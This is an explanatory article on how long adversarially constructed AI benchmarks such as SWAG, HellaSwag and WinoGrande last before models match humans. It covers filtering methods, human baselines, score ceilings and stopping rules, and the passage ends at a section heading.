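# How long adversarially built test sets last before frontier AI models solve them

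## How these test sets are built and how their lifetime is counted

A benchmark is a shared test for AI models. It consists of a set of questions with known answers and a metric, a rule that turns a model's answers into one number, such as the percentage correct. Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021), in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, add that a community of researchers must adopt the test as a common way to compare methods before it counts as a benchmark.

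The builders of a failure set write, filter or select items because a strong model of the day got them wrong, or design items around a known weakness of AI. Most benchmarks instead sample a kind of task, such as reading comprehension or school mathematics, without regard to which questions machines find hard. Well-known failure sets include SWAG and its successor HellaSwag (choosing how a description continues), WinoGrande (working out what a pronoun refers to), Adversarial NLI (judging whether one text follows from another), BIG-Bench Hard (a mix of reasoning tasks), Humanity's Last Exam (expert-level exam questions) and ARC-AGI (visual puzzles). Each tested something that AI could not do when the set came out. A set's lifetime is the time from its release until AI can do what it tests, and the length depends on how one counts.

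### Why researchers began collecting failures

Failure sets grew out of a problem in natural language inference, a task in which a model reads a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the hypothesis is definitely true, definitely false or possibly true given the premise. For the large training and test sets, crowd workers read a premise and wrote one hypothesis of each kind.

Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple word-counting classifier to do this task without seeing the premise. Because the correct label depends on the premise, the classifier should have done no better than always naming the most common label, which scores 34% on SNLI, the best-known set of the time. It scored 67%, because the workers who wrote the hypotheses had left cues in their wording. To contradict a premise, they often used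 "nobody" or "no". To write something that followed from it, they often replaced a specific word with a general one, such as "dog" with "animal". Hypotheses that were only possibly true tended to be longer. Some of these habits may have come from the instructions, whose sample answer turned two dogs in a field into animals outdoors.

Models given the premise relied on the same cues. Gururangan and colleagues retrained three, and the best scored 93.4% on the items the premise-blind classifier got right and 72.7% on the rest. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) found that premise-blind classifiers also do well on inference data written by language models, so changing who writes the items does not remove the problem.

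Removing every item the blind classifier solves is not enough if done only once, because, as Gururangan and colleagues noticed, the removal can create new cues. If all the contradictions containing "no" are deleted, for example, the word then appears mostly under the other two labels and becomes a cue for them.

### Four ways to build a failure set

*SWAG* (Zellers, Bisk and colleagues, 2018) used a procedure named adversarial filtering to choose wrong answers that models can't easily spot. In an invented example, an item begins "A cook pulls a tray out of the oven. She..." and its true ending is "sets it on the counter to cool". A language model generates many wrong endings, such as "slices the oven into a bowl". The procedure trains classifiers on part of the data to tell real endings from generated ones, then replaces the wrong endings that they spot too easily in the other part. It splits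 the data again and repeats these steps until the classifiers do little better than guessing. People then check that the remaining items make sense. WinoGrande used a later version, AFLite, which deletes easy items entirely instead of replacing their wrong answers.

The adversary model is the one whose errors determine which items stay in the test set, and the choice of adversary affects how other models score. Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, ran AFLite on existing test sets with 18 different adversaries. On one inference set where most models had scored between 80% and 90%, filtering with a strong adversary lowered every model's score to 45% or below, not far above the one-third expected from guessing. Scores fell most for models built on the same base as the adversary, and the ranking of the others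 changed with the adversary. So part of a set's early difficulty can be specific to one model rather than common to AI in general, and a new model may score several points higher just because it differs from the adversary.

People can also search for items that a model gets wrong. In human-and-model-in-the-loop collection, a person writes items and a model answers each one as it is written. Suppose the context reads "The museum closes only on Mondays and Tuesdays" and the writer has to produce a statement that is definitely true. She writes "The museum opens five days a week", and the model wrongly labels it as merely possible. *Adversarial NLI* (Nie, Williams and colleagues, 2019) admitted such an item to the test set only if two other people agreed with the writer's label, with a third to break a tie. The model used in the first round scores zero on that round's test set because the set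 contains only items it got wrong. Humanity's Last Exam uses a related rule, in which experts write the questions and test them against several leading models.

It takes less work to go through an existing collection and keep the tasks that models failed. BIG-Bench was a community effort with 204 tasks. According to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), BIG-Bench Hard contains 23 of them that had enough examples and simple scoring, and on which no language model had outperformed the average human rater. An invented item of this type is "The red book stands left of the blue one, and the green book stands right of the blue one. Which is in the middle?" Models may well have got this particular question right, but it enters the set because they did badly on the task as a whole. Selecting tasks by score also leaves shortcuts in place. *BIG-Bench Extra Hard*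 (Kazemi, Fatemi and colleagues, 2025) points to a BIG-Bench Hard task on naming shapes from drawing code, where three "draw a line" commands always meant a triangle.

The last approach begins with a theory about what machines lack. A Winograd schema, for example, is a sentence containing a pronoun whose referent depends on meaning rather than grammar. In "Marta lent Inês her tent because she was going camping", "she" refers to Inês, but adding "not" before "going" makes it refer to Marta. The writer needs no model, only the suspicion that word statistics will not reveal who is meant. ARC-AGI, in which the solver must find the rule behind a few coloured grids, also began with a theory of this kind. The risk is that the theory is wrong. When Kazemi and colleagues wanted a harder logic task, they first made the true-or-false expressions much longer, but their test model could solve them at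 any length by writing them as a line of Python code. They ended up mixing methods, inventing tasks around skills they thought were weak and then making each task harder until two reference models scored below 70%.

### When the clock starts and stops

A test set's lifetime can be counted from several dates. Adversarial NLI appeared as a preprint in 2019 and in conference proceedings in 2020, and BIG-Bench Hard did so in 2022 and 2023. If a set lasts only a year or two, the choice of start date noticeably changes its measured lifetime. The most defensible start is the day the data became public, which is usually close to the preprint date, because nobody can test a model on questions they do not have.

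The end of a test set's lifetime is harder to define. Researchers call a set saturated when it stops showing a gap, but they mean different gaps. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) found no agreed definition and three meanings in use: scores are near the human score, scores have reached a fixed ceiling, or the top models no longer differ measurably.

The oldest threshold for counting a test set as solved is the human baseline, the score people reached on it. Nie and colleagues had this threshold in mind when they gave the handwritten-digit set MNIST a life of about 15 years. The baseline depends on whether it measures individuals or a group. In *HellaSwag*, Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019) put each question to five crowd workers and took the majority answer, which was right 95.6% of the time. A majority vote overstates how well one person would do. If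 five people each get 85% of a set of two-choice questions right, and their mistakes are independent, their majority is right 97% of the time. Real people tend to miss the same questions, so the true gain is smaller, but it can still raise the baseline enough to change the date when a set counts as solved.

*What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues, 2023) examined how human performance was measured on SuperGLUE, a popular collection of ten language tasks. The human score was based on majority votes for most tasks and a plain average for one. For several tasks, people were tested on a sample of 100 questions, which in one case was 3% of the test given to models. Where pay was reported, it ranged from $3.60 to $23.75 an hour. *HumanVQA* (2026) found that 52 of 101 reports of benchmarks for models that handle images and text gave no human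 baseline.

A score ceiling depends on the answer key instead. It is the highest score a correct solver could get, given the errors in the set. If a share *w* of the items have a wrong answer in the key, and a further share *a* are so ambiguous that a correct solver matches the key only with probability *g*, then

ceiling = 1 − *w* − *a*(1 − *g*).

If 3% of items are wrong (*w*), 4% are ambiguous (*a*), and a model has even odds on the ambiguous ones, the ceiling is 95%. Estimating *w* and *a* requires relabelling the data by hand, so the estimates are often published years late or never. Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) relabelled samples from fifteen older benchmarks for *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* and found faults in up to 30% of the items in some reading-comprehension sets.

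Failure sets probably have lower score ceilings than ordinary test sets, because a correct answer counts as a failure when the answer key is wrong. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (Guo, 2026) provides the clearest measurement, using the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs. Overall, 11.1% of the images had a wrong label, compared with 61% of the 1,892 images that all 66 classifiers got wrong. Human checking seems able to limit this problem. In ImageNet-A, a published failure set for which people picked out clear pictures after the screening, about 10% of the labels were wrong, no worse than in ImageNet itself. The evidence for language is thinner but points the same way. Phang and colleagues found that adversarial filtering favours items on which human annotators disagree.

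Some papers avoid relabelling by using a round number as the threshold. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) counts a benchmark as saturated above 90%. This threshold is easy to apply across many sets, but it may be above one set's ceiling and well below human scores on another.

Akhtar and colleagues prefer to ask whether the test still separates the best models, and they grade the answer on an index from 0 to 1. The reasoning comes from sampling statistics. A model that scores *s* on *n* questions has a standard error of about √(*s*(1 − *s*)/*n*). For two models near 90% on 1,000 questions, chance alone can produce a gap of roughly 2.6 points (at the usual 95% level), so a smaller lead is weak evidence that one model is better. To count the set as saturated, they also require the leaders to be near the highest score it seems to allow. If the five best models all score around 40%, the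 set has stagnated, and a new kind of model may separate their scores again. This rule needs no human baseline and can give a different result from one, because models may outscore people and still differ clearly from each other.

### Fine-tuned and prompted scores

Whichever rule applies, someone has to choose which scores to compare with it. A fine-tuned score comes from a model trained on the set's own training examples, often tens of thousands of them. A prompted score comes from a general-purpose model given only instructions, or a few worked examples, in its input.

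Prompted and fine-tuned scores on the same test can be far apart on the same day. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) introduced GPT-3, which scored 79.3% on HellaSwag when its prompt included a few examples. The best fine-tuned model scored 85.6%. On WinoGrande, the scores were 77.7% and 84.6%. People scored higher than both models, with 95.6% on HellaSwag and 94.0% on WinoGrande. Prompted scores also depend on the prompt. With no worked examples, GPT-3's WinoGrande score fell to 70.2%. Asking for a chain of thought, which is reasoning the model writes before its answer, can change the score again.

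Fine-tuned models therefore tended to cross a given line first in those years. As Brown and colleagues point out, however, fine-tuning lets a model learn a data set's accidental cues, which makes comparison with people doubtful, since people do not study thousands of past questions before they sit the test. A prompted score is closer to the human situation and to how most people now use AI, but the test questions may have been in the web text on which the model trained. BIG-Bench Hard and Humanity's Last Exam are tests for general-purpose models and have no large training set to fine-tune on, so they do not offer a choice between the two kinds of score.

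### One score history, three lifetimes

Suppose a failure set of 1,000 questions has been public since January 2020. The human baseline, based on the majority vote of five people, is 88%, and the ceiling is the 95% worked out above. Researchers test the leading models once a year by prompting them.

| Test date | Best model | Fifth-best model |
|---|---|---|
| January 2020 | 41% | 33% |
| January 2021 | 72% | 58% |
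| January 2022 | 89% | 80% |
| January 2023 | 92% | 87% |
| January 2024 | 94% | 92.5% |
| January 2025 | 95% | 94% |

The set lasted two years, until January 2022, when measured by the human baseline. It lasted four years when measured by loss of separation. In January 2024 the best and fifth-best models were only 1.5 points apart, chance could account for a gap of 2.2 points, and both models were close to the ceiling. The set lasted five years when measured by the score ceiling.

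Small changes in the set-up would shift these dates. If a model fine-tuned on the set's training questions had scored 90% in January 2021, the human-baseline lifetime would halve to one year. If the test had only 100 questions, chance could explain a gap of almost ten points, so the top five would already have been indistinguishable in January 2022, though not yet near the ceiling. Yearly testing also makes the dates less precise, because a model able to score above 88% may have existed for months before anyone tested it.

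### Sets that have not reached the end

Some sets have no end date yet. If the relabelling in the example had put the ceiling at 97%, no model would have reached it by January 2025, and under the ceiling rule we would know only that the set had lasted at least five years. Statisticians call this a censored case, meaning that observation stopped before the event happened, so only a lower bound is known. The same problem occurs in medical studies when some patients are still alive at the end.

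People can also stop using a test set. Vendrow and colleagues describe a common pattern in which benchmark scores start below 50% and level off at around 90–95%, and developers then move on to something harder. BIG-Bench Hard followed this pattern, and Kazemi and colleagues report that it disappeared from the evaluation reports of new models once scores had passed 90%. A set retired at that stage may have met the human-baseline rule but still be censored under the ceiling rule, in which case the date of its last published test gives a lower bound on its lifetime.

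Leaving out unsolved test sets makes lifetimes look shorter than they are, because the hardest sets are the most likely to remain unsolved. For example, if three sets lasted one, two and three years and a fourth is still unsolved after six, the three solved sets average two years. Counting the fourth as six years raises the average to three, which is still too low because the fourth set's lifetime will exceed six years by an unknown amount.

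## Sentence endings chosen to fool models (SWAG and HellaSwag)

In both SWAG and HellaSwag, a model reads the start of a short description and picks the most plausible of four endings. One ending is real and a language model wrote the other three. One SWAG item begins with a man pouring raw egg into a pan. In the real ending, he lifts the pan and moves it around to spread the eggs. In the machine-written endings, he drops the pan onto a plate, stirs dough into a kite or swirls something under an adhesive. The best model tested at SWAG's release assigned the plate ending a probability of 93%.

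### How the filter chose wrong endings

For SWAG, Zellers and colleagues took pairs of consecutive captions from YouTube clips and films. The first caption and the subject of the second became the context, and the rest of the second caption became the real ending. An LSTM, an older type of neural network that reads text word by word, then wrote 1,023 other endings for each context. Adversarial filtering cut these to nine:

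1. Assign nine of the machine-written endings to each context. Split the contexts at random, with 80% for training and 20% for testing.
2. Train a classifier *f* on the training part to score how real an ending looks.
3. In the test part, look for easy endings. A wrong ending *j* is easy if *f*(real) > *f*(*j*), meaning that the classifier can tell it from the real one. Replace two easy endings per context with unused ones that have higher scores.
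4. Make a new random split and repeat until the classifier's accuracy stops falling.

Because the split changes every time, each context eventually lands in the test part, and the finished set is hard however one divides it.

The classifier combined four small networks that used only stylistic features, such as an ending's length, its choice of words and how predictable its wording was. The classifier's accuracy fell from about 60% to near chance. Some endings are absurd in any context (riding a horse using a hose, for example), but the team deliberately filtered on style alone.

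Crowd workers then ranked the real ending against five of the nine remaining endings. The team kept the real ending as the right answer if a worker ranked it first or second, which happened 74% of the time. The finished dataset had 113,000 questions and cost about $23,000.

### BERT's score two months later

The best model tested in the August 2018 SWAG paper was ESIM+ELMo, an inference model built on an early pretrained language model. It scored 59.2% after training on SWAG questions, while guessing would score 25%. For the human baseline, five crowd workers and one author answered 100 questions. A single worker scored 82.8%, the author 85%, and the majority vote of the five workers 88%.

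In October 2018, researchers at Google introduced BERT, a language model pretrained on books and Wikipedia. *BERT* (2018) reports that the larger version scored 86.3% on SWAG after fine-tuning. That was above the author's score but below the majority vote's 88%. The majority vote was scored on only 100 questions, which gives a margin of error of about six points either way, so the data could not show that people were still ahead.

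RoBERTa, a version of BERT trained for longer on more text, was the first model to clearly beat the majority vote. HyperAI's *Common Sense Reasoning On Swag* lists it at 89.9% in July 2019, and DeBERTa, a related model from June 2020, at 90.8%. SWAG therefore lasted two months measured against one expert and eleven months measured against a majority of five.

The score ceiling is harder to determine, but the SWAG paper allows a rough estimate. ESIM+ELMo missed about 41% of the questions. For 100 of these, workers compared the official answer with the model's choice. They preferred the official answer 94% of the time and cited a tie between the two endings in 12% of cases. If 6% of the missed questions have a wrong key and 12% are 50/50 guesses, the ceiling is about 95%, and faults among the other questions would lower it further. DeBERTa was still some way below that. Under the ceiling rule,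 SWAG is a censored case that lasted at least 22 months, by which time researchers had a harder successor to work on.

### What BERT had learned

A New York Times headline about BERT's result read "finally, a machine that can finish your sentence." But in November 2018, *How Reasonable are Common-Sense Reasoning Tasks* questioned whether high scores on SWAG and a similar test showed that a model had common sense.

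To investigate this, Zellers and colleagues trained and tested BERT on altered versions of SWAG for the HellaSwag paper. With the questions intact, BERT scored 86.7% on the validation set, a second batch of held-out questions. When they removed the context, leaving only the four endings, it still scored 74.8%. When they kept the context but scrambled the words in each ending, its score fell by less than ten points. With no context and scrambled endings, it scored 60.4%, slightly higher than ESIM+ELMo's score on the intact test set.

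BERT could therefore answer most questions from the choice of words in the endings. It had learned to tell human writing from the LSTM's, which required little knowledge of what would happen next in the situation described. The HellaSwag paper called such models "rapid surface learners" because their high scores came largely from picking up a data set's quirks during fine-tuning. In a separate test, BERT approached the human score only after more than 16,000 training examples. Pretraining must have contributed too, since BERT needed only 64 examples to overtake ESIM+ELMo, which had trained on the whole set.

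A stronger filter would not have made SWAG hard for BERT. When the team repeated the filtering with BERT as the classifier, BERT's accuracy on the LSTM's endings never fell below about 75%, because the pool held too few endings that could pass for human writing. Its accuracy fell below 30% when the endings came from GPT, an early OpenAI language model that wrote much better text.

### A better writer and a stronger filter

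HellaSwag, released in May 2019, used both improvements. GPT generated the wrong endings, and BERT-Large was the adversary model. The team dropped the film captions, kept the YouTube ones and added passages from WikiHow, a website of how-to articles.

One WikiHow item suggests blaming technology for unfinished homework. The real continuation is that most people, teachers included, have had technical problems. BERT-Large gave a 62% probability to a false ending about flying at high speed on a plane and needing a traffic report. Zellers and colleagues suspected that the model was matching words, because the plane, the traffic and a laptop mentioned later in that ending are all associated with technology.

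Filtering was less effective with longer endings. On WikiHow passages, it lowered BERT's accuracy to about 35% with one-sentence endings, 40% with two sentences and 50% with three. Longer endings gave GPT more chances to make a mistake that BERT could detect, but they also made the task easier for people. The team chose two-sentence endings.

The video captions were much shorter and caused the opposite problem. Filtering lowered BERT's score to 25.5%, but people scored only 60%, probably because many of the surviving "wrong" endings were reasonable. Workers reviewed the endings several times, and the team replaced those the workers found realistic, which raised the human score to 94%. The final 70,000 questions were those on which workers most reliably chose the official answer. This selection removed bad questions but also raised the human baseline, because questions that confused people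 were less likely to be kept.

At HellaSwag's release, fine-tuned BERT-Large scored 47.3% on it, while humans scored 95.6%. BERT-Large was still the best model tested, even though the filter had selected endings to fool it. GPT scored 41.7% and ESIM+ELMo 33.3%. Training on SWAG barely helped, as BERT-Large fine-tuned on SWAG scored 34.6% on HellaSwag.

The HellaSwag paper also considers how long the test might last. In one experiment, a smaller BERT was used to filter the endings, and BERT-Large, which has three times as many parameters (adjustable numbers), was tested on the result. BERT-Large scored 63%, so a moderately stronger model did not solve the task. The paper then plots accuracy against computing time for known models and extends the line. By that estimate, reaching the human score would take more than 100,000 years on a single graphics card of the day, unless algorithms improved.

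### From 47% to 95%

Less than ten weeks after HellaSwag's release, RoBERTa scored 85.2% on the test questions, according to the leaderboard kept by Zellers and colleagues, who never published the answers. RoBERTa had essentially the same design as BERT, yet it closed more than three-quarters of the gap between BERT's score and that of humans.

The rest took more than three years. OpenCodePapers' *sentence completion on hellaswag*, a dated list of published scores, shows DeBERTa at 93.0% in June 2020. In *UNICORN on RAINBOW* (2021), a model with 11 billion parameters reached 93.9% after training on six common-sense test sets together. *Task Compass* (2022) reported the first of these scores above the human baseline, 95.94% on the official test. Its system, CompassMTL, used three models that were trained on groups of related data sets and then fine-tuned on HellaSwag. Each was hundreds of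 times smaller than the largest general-purpose models at the time.

General-purpose models took longer to reach that level through prompting alone. GPT-3 scored 79.3% in May 2020, and almost two years later Google's PaLM scored only 83.8%. In March 2023, OpenAI reported 85.5% for GPT-3.5 and 95.3% for GPT-4, both with ten worked examples in the prompt.

| Date | Model | Kind of score | HellaSwag score | Source |
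|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2019 | BERT-Large | Fine-tuned | 47.3% | Zellers and colleagues |
| July 2019 | RoBERTa | Fine-tuned | 85.2% | Zellers and colleagues |
| May 2020 | GPT-3 | Prompted | 79.3% | Brown and colleagues |
| June 2020 | DeBERTa | Fine-tuned | 93.0% | OpenCodePapers |
| March 2021 | UNICORN | Fine-tuned | 93.9% | *UNICORN on RAINBOW* |
| April 2022 | PaLM | Prompted | 83.8% | OpenCodePapers |
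| October 2022 | CompassMTL | Fine-tuned | 95.9% | *Task Compass* |
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | Prompted | 95.3% | Zellers and colleagues |

In a 2023 post for the company Contextual AI, Kiela, Thrush and colleagues described HellaSwag as "basically solved". That holds for the overall score, but GPT-4 beat people on only one of the test's two halves. It scored 98.0% on WikiHow passages, against 96.5% for people, but 90.1% on video captions, against 94.0%. One possible reason is that GPT-4 saw the real WikiHow continuations in training, since the articles are on the public web even though the answer key was secret. Another is that the caption questions contain more mistakes.

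### Faulty questions

The most thorough audit is *What the HellaSwag?* (Chizhov, Nee and colleagues, 2025). It mentions a 2023 check in which Edwin Chen examined 300 questions and estimated that 36% contained errors. The 2025 audit used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to examine all 10,042 validation questions, the part of HellaSwag with public answers.

Claude found bad grammar in 40% of the contexts and at least one nonsensical wrong ending in 85% of the questions. These flaws do not necessarily change which answer is right, and a nonsensical wrong ending makes a question easier. Three other problems affect the scoring directly. Claude disagreed with the official answer on 3.7% of questions, judged another ending just as good on 21.1% and found every ending implausible on 4.1%. All three were more common in the video captions than in WikiHow.

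The estimate for equally good endings is unreliable. For a later version of the paper, which used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash as the annotator, two people examined 100 questions. They picked the same best ending on 86% of them. When they listed other endings that fitted equally well, their lists overlapped by only 7%, and each person's overlap with Gemini was 3%. The team decided that this judgment was too subjective to use in further analysis. Claude's 3.7% is more reliable, though the prompt told Claude which answer was supposed to be right, which may have made it less likely to disagree.

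Chizhov and colleagues also repeated the test that had exposed SWAG. They removed the context and asked models to choose from the endings alone, though for video captions they kept the first words of the sentence. Qwen 2.5, an open model with 32 billion parameters, scored 92% on the full questions and 70% without the context. OLMo 2, another open model of that size, fell from 86% to 50%. Both lower scores were far above the 25% expected from guessing. Across all the models tested, an average of 68% of answers stayed the same without the context. Many of those answers were wrong both times, so memorised answer keys cannot be the main explanation.

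BERT had been fine-tuned on thousands of SWAG questions and could learn patterns in the LSTM's endings from them. The newer models did well without the context even though the researchers gave them no such training. They seem to recognise which ending makes sense on its own, and the endings GPT generated in 2019 often do not. The context still matters for some questions, since Qwen got a quarter of the questions right only when it could read the whole item.

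The way researchers collect answers also affects the score. Qwen scored 92% when the team showed it all four endings and asked it to choose one, but 84% when they compared the probability it assigned to each ending. That eight-point difference is larger than the improvement from DeBERTa in 2020 to CompassMTL in 2022.

The audit produced GoldenSwag, a cleaned set of 1,525 questions, or 15% of the validation set. The team removed questions with wrong answer keys, several good endings, bad grammar in any part, or endings that differed too much in length. They also removed any question that at least seven of their ten models could answer without the context. Larger models scored higher on GoldenSwag than on HellaSwag, which suggests that some of their remaining mistakes on HellaSwag were due to faulty questions. Small models scored lower, and without the context they did worse than guessing,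 probably because the filter had removed the questions these same models could answer that way. A new model might still use other cues to answer some of the remaining questions without the context.

### The ceiling and the lifetimes

If the only problem is that 3.7% of the official answers are wrong, the highest achievable score on HellaSwag is 96.3%. Treating every question with equally good endings as a coin toss would lower that to about 86%. People and several models have scored around 95%, so the 86% estimate is hard to believe unless they can tell which of two sensible endings a person wrote. CompassMTL scored 95.94%, and on a test of 10,000 questions, chance could explain the difference between that and 96.3%.

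A recent result casts doubt even on the higher estimate. LLM Reference, a website that tracks model scores, lists a top HellaSwag score of 99.1%, which it recorded in October 2026 from an internal test at the internet company Cloudflare. If 3.7% of the answers in the key were wrong, a model could score that high only by giving some of those wrong answers. Either Claude overcounted the errors or the model had learned the answer key, which is public for the validation questions. It is hard to tell which, because the listing does not include the testing software.

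The human baseline comes from 400 questions and has a margin of error of about two points either way, so UNICORN's 93.9% in March 2021 was already statistically indistinguishable from human performance. The lifetimes below are counted from May 2019.

| Stopping rule | First system to meet it | Lifetime |
|---|---|---|
| Score above 90% | DeBERTa, June 2020 | 1 year 1 month |
| Fine-tuned score within the human baseline's margin of error | UNICORN, March 2021 | 1 year 10 months |
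| Fine-tuned score above the human baseline | CompassMTL, October 2022 | 3 years 5 months |
| Score statistically level with a ceiling of 96.3% | CompassMTL, October 2022 | 3 years 5 months |
| Prompted score within the human baseline's margin of error | GPT-4, March 2023 | 3 years 10 months |
| Top prompted models no longer measurably different | None by March 2024 | At least 4 years 10 months |

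Under the last rule, HellaSwag is a censored case because developers of leading models stopped reporting scores before enough scores had clustered at the top. In May 2026, the score tracker LLM Stats still ranked Claude 3 Opus, a model from March 2024, first at 95.4%, followed by GPT-4 at 95.3% and Gemini 1.5 Pro at 93.3%. With 10,000 questions, chance explains a gap of only about 0.6 points at this level, so the test could still distinguish the third model from the first two.

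Zellers closed the hidden-test leaderboard in November 2024, saying most people had always used the validation set anyway. The research institute Ai2, which hosted the leaderboard that CompassMTL topped, has also stopped accepting entries and planned to archive its site in May 2025.

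## Pronoun puzzles filtered to remove shortcuts (WinoGrande)

WinoGrande is a larger version of the Winograd Schema Challenge, a set of pronoun puzzles that the computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed in 2010 as an alternative to the Turing test.

Each schema is a pair of sentences that differ by one word, which changes what the pronoun refers to. The best-known pair begins "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too" and ends in either "large" or "small". "It" refers to the trophy in the first version and the suitcase in the second. A program that ignores the differing word, for example by always choosing the nearest noun, gets one sentence right and the other wrong, so it scores 50%, no better than guessing.

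Levesque also excluded sentences that word association could solve. For example, if a sentence says that a racecar zoomed past a school bus because "it" was going so fast, a program can tell that "it" means the racecar just from having seen "racecar" and "fast" together often enough.

### From 273 sentences to 44,000

Good schemas are hard to write. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) reports that Ernest Davis wrote most of the originals at about three an hour, and that the standard collection has only 273 sentences. Programs still struggled with such problems for years, and the best of six at a 2016 competition scored 58% on similar pronoun problems. In November 2019, about eight years after the original sentences appeared, a model reached 90.1% on them.

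In a 2011 email to Davis, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter predicted that the challenge would inspire "ultra-clever brute-force techniques" that solved the puzzles without understanding language. Kocijan and colleagues, including Davis, concluded that he had been right.

The model that scored 90.1% had trained on WinoGrande. Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues built that set for *WinoGrande* (2019) by paying crowd workers $0.40 for each pair of sentences. Writers tend to repeat themselves, so the team gave each one a random WikiHow article and asked them to use a word from it in both sentences, which had to share at least 70% of their words. Three other workers then answered each question, and the team dropped questions that these workers got wrong, found ambiguous or could answer from the words around the pronoun alone. About 50,000 of the 56,000 questions in the July 2019 version,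 the first, passed this check.

### How AFLite picks the questions to remove

Checking questions one at a time does not reveal patterns that run through the whole collection. In one pair of questions, a rock kept its balance on a mountain while a log tumbled down. One version explained this by saying "it" was "better" situated for stability, and the other said "poorly". A model that learns to match positive words with the object that did well and negative words with the one that did badly can answer many such questions without knowing anything about rocks or logs.

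AFLite looks for such patterns without anyone having to name them. Unlike SWAG's filter, it deletes whole questions, and it runs its large model only once. In the July 2019 version, it worked as follows:

1. Fine-tune BERT on 5,000 questions, using another 1,000 to choose the settings. Discard all 6,000.
2. Use this BERT to turn each of the remaining 44,000 or so questions into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text. The embeddings stay fixed from here on.
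3. Pick 15,000 questions at random and train a linear classifier on their embeddings. This is a very simple model that adds up the numbers with different weights to choose an answer. Let it answer all the other questions. Repeat with 64 random splits.
4. Give each question *e* a predictability score:

   score(*e*) = correct predictions for *e* ÷ all predictions for *e*

Only predictions from classifiers that did not train on *e* count.
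5. Delete the 500 highest-scoring questions, skipping any that score below 0.75.
6. Repeat from step 3 with the remaining questions. Stop when fewer than 500 questions qualify for deletion in a round, or when fewer than 15,000 questions are left.

In the first round, a typical question is left out of the training sample in about 42 of the 64 splits. If the classifiers answer it correctly in 38 of those, the question scores 0.90 and is a candidate for deletion.

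To check the result, Sakaguchi and colleagues measured the separation between the embeddings of questions with different correct options. The filter lowered this separation from 0.66 to 0.02, where zero means no difference, while deleting questions at random left it at 0.65.

A simple classifier can find the answer in a BERT embedding if the embedding captures either a shortcut or the meaning of the sentence. AFLite deletes the question in both cases, so the test set consists of questions that were hard to answer from BERT's embeddings, for whatever reason.

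The team published a revised version in November 2019, with RoBERTa as the adversary, and later models were tested on it. It has 43,972 questions, of which 12,282 passed the filter. The 1,767 test questions, whose answers are secret, and the 1,267 validation questions, whose answers are public, come from those 12,282. The questions the filter removed are still available for training.

AFLite also separated many of the twins, because it scored each sentence individually. Only 568 of the validation questions still have their partner. The others have lost the protection against shortcuts that the schema format was meant to provide. Kocijan and colleagues consider many WinoGrande questions too flawed to count as Winograd schemas.

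### Fine-tuned and prompted scores

In the November 2019 version, fine-tuned RoBERTa scored 79.1% and people scored 94.0%. The human baseline is the majority vote of three crowd workers on each question.

*UNICORN on RAINBOW* reported a WinoGrande score of 86.6% for its model, UNICORN, in March 2021. According to a footnote, this score is the area under a learning curve, which averages performance over training sets of different sizes, although the paper lists it beside accuracy figures for other tests. UNICORN's accuracy after fine-tuning was 91.3%, according to HyperAI's *Common Sense Reasoning On Winogrande*, a list of published results.

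In February 2022, *ST-MoE* reported 96.1% for a fine-tuned model with 269 billion parameters, the first score above the human baseline of 94.0%. The score comes from the validation set, which researchers often use to choose between versions of a model, so it may be slightly too high. With 1,267 questions, the margin of error is about one point either way, which is smaller than the model's 2.1-point lead.

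Prompted models were far behind. GPT-3's best score was 77.7%, and GPT-4 reached 87.5% in March 2023 with five examples in its prompt. The highest score for a prompted model on HyperAI's list is 88.5%, which Claude 3 Opus reached in March 2024.

| Date | Model | Kind of score | WinoGrande score | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2019 | RoBERTa | Fine-tuned | 79.1% | Sakaguchi and colleagues |
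| May 2020 | GPT-3 | Prompted | 77.7% | Brown and colleagues |
| March 2021 | UNICORN | Fine-tuned | 91.3% | HyperAI |
| February 2022 | ST-MoE | Fine-tuned | 96.1% (validation set) | *ST-MoE* |
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | Prompted | 87.5% | HyperAI |
| March 2024 | Claude 3 Opus | Prompted | 88.5% | HyperAI |

### An end date that fits neither kind of score

GPT-4 scored 87.5% on WinoGrande, 6.5 points below the human baseline, yet Killed by LLM, a popular website that tracks benchmarks language models have beaten, lists WinoGrande as beaten by GPT-4 in 2023. When GPT-4's score came out, no model had passed the baseline through prompting alone, though ST-MoE had passed it with fine-tuning 13 months earlier.

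One way to defend the 2023 date is to compare GPT-4 with a typical worker instead of the baseline, which is a majority vote of three workers. A typical worker may have scored anywhere from 85% (if the three workers' mistakes were independent) to 94% (if they all made the same mistakes). GPT-4's score falls inside that range, so it may or may not have outscored a typical worker.

The highest achievable score is also uncertain. *WinoWhat* (Gevers, De Marez and colleagues, 2025) reviewed the validation questions and rejected 82 of them (6.5%) for faults such as bad grammar or an answer that word association gives away. If a perfect solver could only guess on those, it would score 96.8% on average. The ceiling may be higher, since a question with a giveaway is still answerable. ST-MoE's 96.1% does not differ significantly from 96.8%.

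The lifetimes below run from July 2019. Counting from the November version would make each of them four months shorter.

| Stopping rule | First system to meet it | Lifetime |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned score above 90% | UNICORN, March 2021 | 1 year 8 months |
| Fine-tuned score above the human baseline | ST-MoE, February 2022 | 2 years 7 months |
| Fine-tuned score statistically level with a ceiling of 96.8% | ST-MoE, February 2022 | 2 years 7 months |
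| End date on Killed by LLM | GPT-4, March 2023 | 3 years 8 months |
| Prompted score above the human baseline | None by March 2024 | At least 4 years 8 months |

The choice of rule changes the lifetime by at least three years. WinoGrande is also a censored case under the loss-of-separation rule. Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 were one point apart, a gap that could be due to chance, but both were well below the 96% that ST-MoE had already achieved.

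### Scoring twins together

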